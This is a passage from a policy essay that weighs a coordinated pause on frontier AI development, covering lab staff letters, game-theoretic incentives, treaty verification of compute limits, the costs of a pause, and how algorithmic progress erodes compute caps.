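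The statement's signatories ask for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown. Early counts in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) suggest that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include other employees, such as lawyers and sales staff. But employees risk little by signing something their chief executive has signed, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many would refuse to work.

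In June, Anthropic had said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. The companies would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Field notes that the necessary verification doesn't yet exist at scale, so for now the offer doesn't require Anthropic to slow down. It could still be useful later, because if all the leading developers made the same offer, none of them would have to go first once verification worked.

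### Whether rivals would go ahead anyway

The usual argument against stopping is that the steps towards superintelligence are hard to avoid because somebody else would take them. It has three premises:

1. Each company or country gains by continuing, whatever the others do.
2. Nobody could reliably detect a rival that continued in secret.
3. If one developer stops alone, this changes only who leads.

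If the first premise is true, the companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each does better by not cooperating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them this way. But whether the premise is true depends on how dangerous the companies think superintelligence is. Suppose a company values winning the race at 100 and a shared pause at 60, and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If its rivals have paused, continuing is worth more to it than pausing only if it thinks its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 4%. At 10%, the expected value of continuing is zero. But if its rivals carry on, the danger exists either way, and the main effect of pausing is to lose the race.

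A company that takes the danger seriously may prefer to stop if the others stop and to continue if they continue. This situation is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies mainly need to reassure each other. Anthropic's offer fits this pattern. Of the 25 researchers Field interviewed, 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But a company that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would still gain by continuing. A pause therefore needs either broad agreement about the danger or penalties large enough to deter companies that doubt it.

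On the second premise, Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs have many ordinary uses. That is clearly true of small runs. Large runs are much easier to inspect, because a few factories make nearly all AI chips and inspectors could track new chips from the start. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, although Scher and colleagues are unsure about one with 1,000. A secret project with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations. With today's algorithms, intelligence services can probably find any cluster that could train a frontier model quickly, though the margin is small.

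Arms control shows that rivals can verify complicated agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, after nine years of intermittent negotiation. The treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. AI companies and governments may not have nine years, but they could copy many of these methods.

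Treaties have a worse record after countries fall out. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and notes that Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty while accusing the United States of breaking it. In these cases the treaty failed because a government was willing to leave it openly, so better detection would probably not have helped. A single departure from an agreement on superintelligence could defeat its purpose.

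An agreement may also become harder to maintain over time. In Gan's model, two countries can keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation lasts until about month 19, or until month 25 if both countries also do matching safety research that each can verify, and until nearly month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact months mean little, but the mechanism seems right. It is a reason to cap chip production during a pause, which the draft treaty permits but doesn't require.

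The third premise is roughly true of a single AI company with close rivals. Anthropic makes this argument about itself and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first". The Center for AI Safety led the statement, and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The statement doesn't ask for a pause, and its signatories would not agree on one. They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster.

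The statement was an attempt to withhold trust from Anthropic just before it sold shares to the public. The sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. It might have raised more without the statement, but Anthropic clearly had little trouble getting money from investors. It now has public shareholders, who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and may object if it pauses alone.

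The premise is weaker for other actors. If the leader stops and keeps its methods secret, its followers have less to copy and may slow down too. No other company is ready to replace ASML, so if the Dutch government stopped it from selling or servicing its most advanced machines, chip makers everywhere would have trouble expanding. The argument from competition therefore explains why AI companies find it hard to stop by themselves, but it gives much less reason to think that their suppliers, or several governments together, couldn't stop them.

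### What a pause would cost

Opponents of a pause argue that it would cause deaths by delaying cures. The investor Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence halved that number as soon as it arrived, a ten-year pause would lead to about 300 million additional deaths.

But extinction would kill about eight billion people. On these assumptions, a ten-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points (300 million divided by eight billion). Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the total risk at around 10%, so the pause would have to remove more than a third of it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause. So would allowing for the time clinical trials take, which would prevent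 even a superintelligence from halving deaths immediately. Existing models would also remain available for medical research during the pause.

The main question is whether people would use the time well. One objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI could do most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may not solve such hard problems quickly, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with the work. This worry is reasonable, but it implies that human researchers would have to make most of the progress with models no better than today's, and nobody knows whether they could do that in ten years or even 50.

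A failed pause could be worse than no pause. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. If a pause ended suddenly after chips had piled up for several years, progress might then be faster than it would have been without the pause.

The treaty would also have political drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments would get new powers to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues concede this, but answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than any inspectorate would. Their answer is convincing only if a superintelligence would give its owners that much power and is likely to arrive soon. Someone who expects slow progress would be accepting new surveillance in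 exchange for protection from a distant danger.

### If better algorithms are enough

Limits on computing power work only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Kaplan attributes most of Anthropic's recent gains to algorithms, and that kind of progress would continue on existing chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty. The table shows how long it would take for a model that needs 10^26 training operations today to fit within the treaty's limits.

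| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until 10^22 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week, so by the dates in the last column anyone with $500,000 could train such a model without telling anybody. Those dates are probably too early, since some algorithms help only in large training runs. But a single idea can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced it by a factor of about seven.

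This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on banned topics, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such a ban is easier to check because few people can advance the frontier and they need computing power to test their ideas. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without other countries noticing. A small group working on a completely different kind of AI, using ordinary computers, would be much harder to find.

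Automated research would undermine both of those advantages. The experts would no longer be rare, and the software feedback loop might run on chips that a company says are serving customers. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, existing models didn't seem clearly able to contribute much to superintelligence, so they saw little danger in letting people keep running them. That assumption looks weaker now, given METR's estimate that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would have to distinguish a model that is doing AI research from one that is writing ordinary software, though the two may look almost the same from outside.

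It would also have to cover far more chips. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The model may fit on a few hard drives, and a company that deletes it can't prove that no copies remain. Barnett therefore classes the development of dangerous models and better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later allow them.

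Countries that wanted to stop at that point could still turn to the draft's last resort, which is to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they are off. But this would also take today's AI away from the more than a billion people who use it, so governments would find it much harder to agree to than a ban on training new models.
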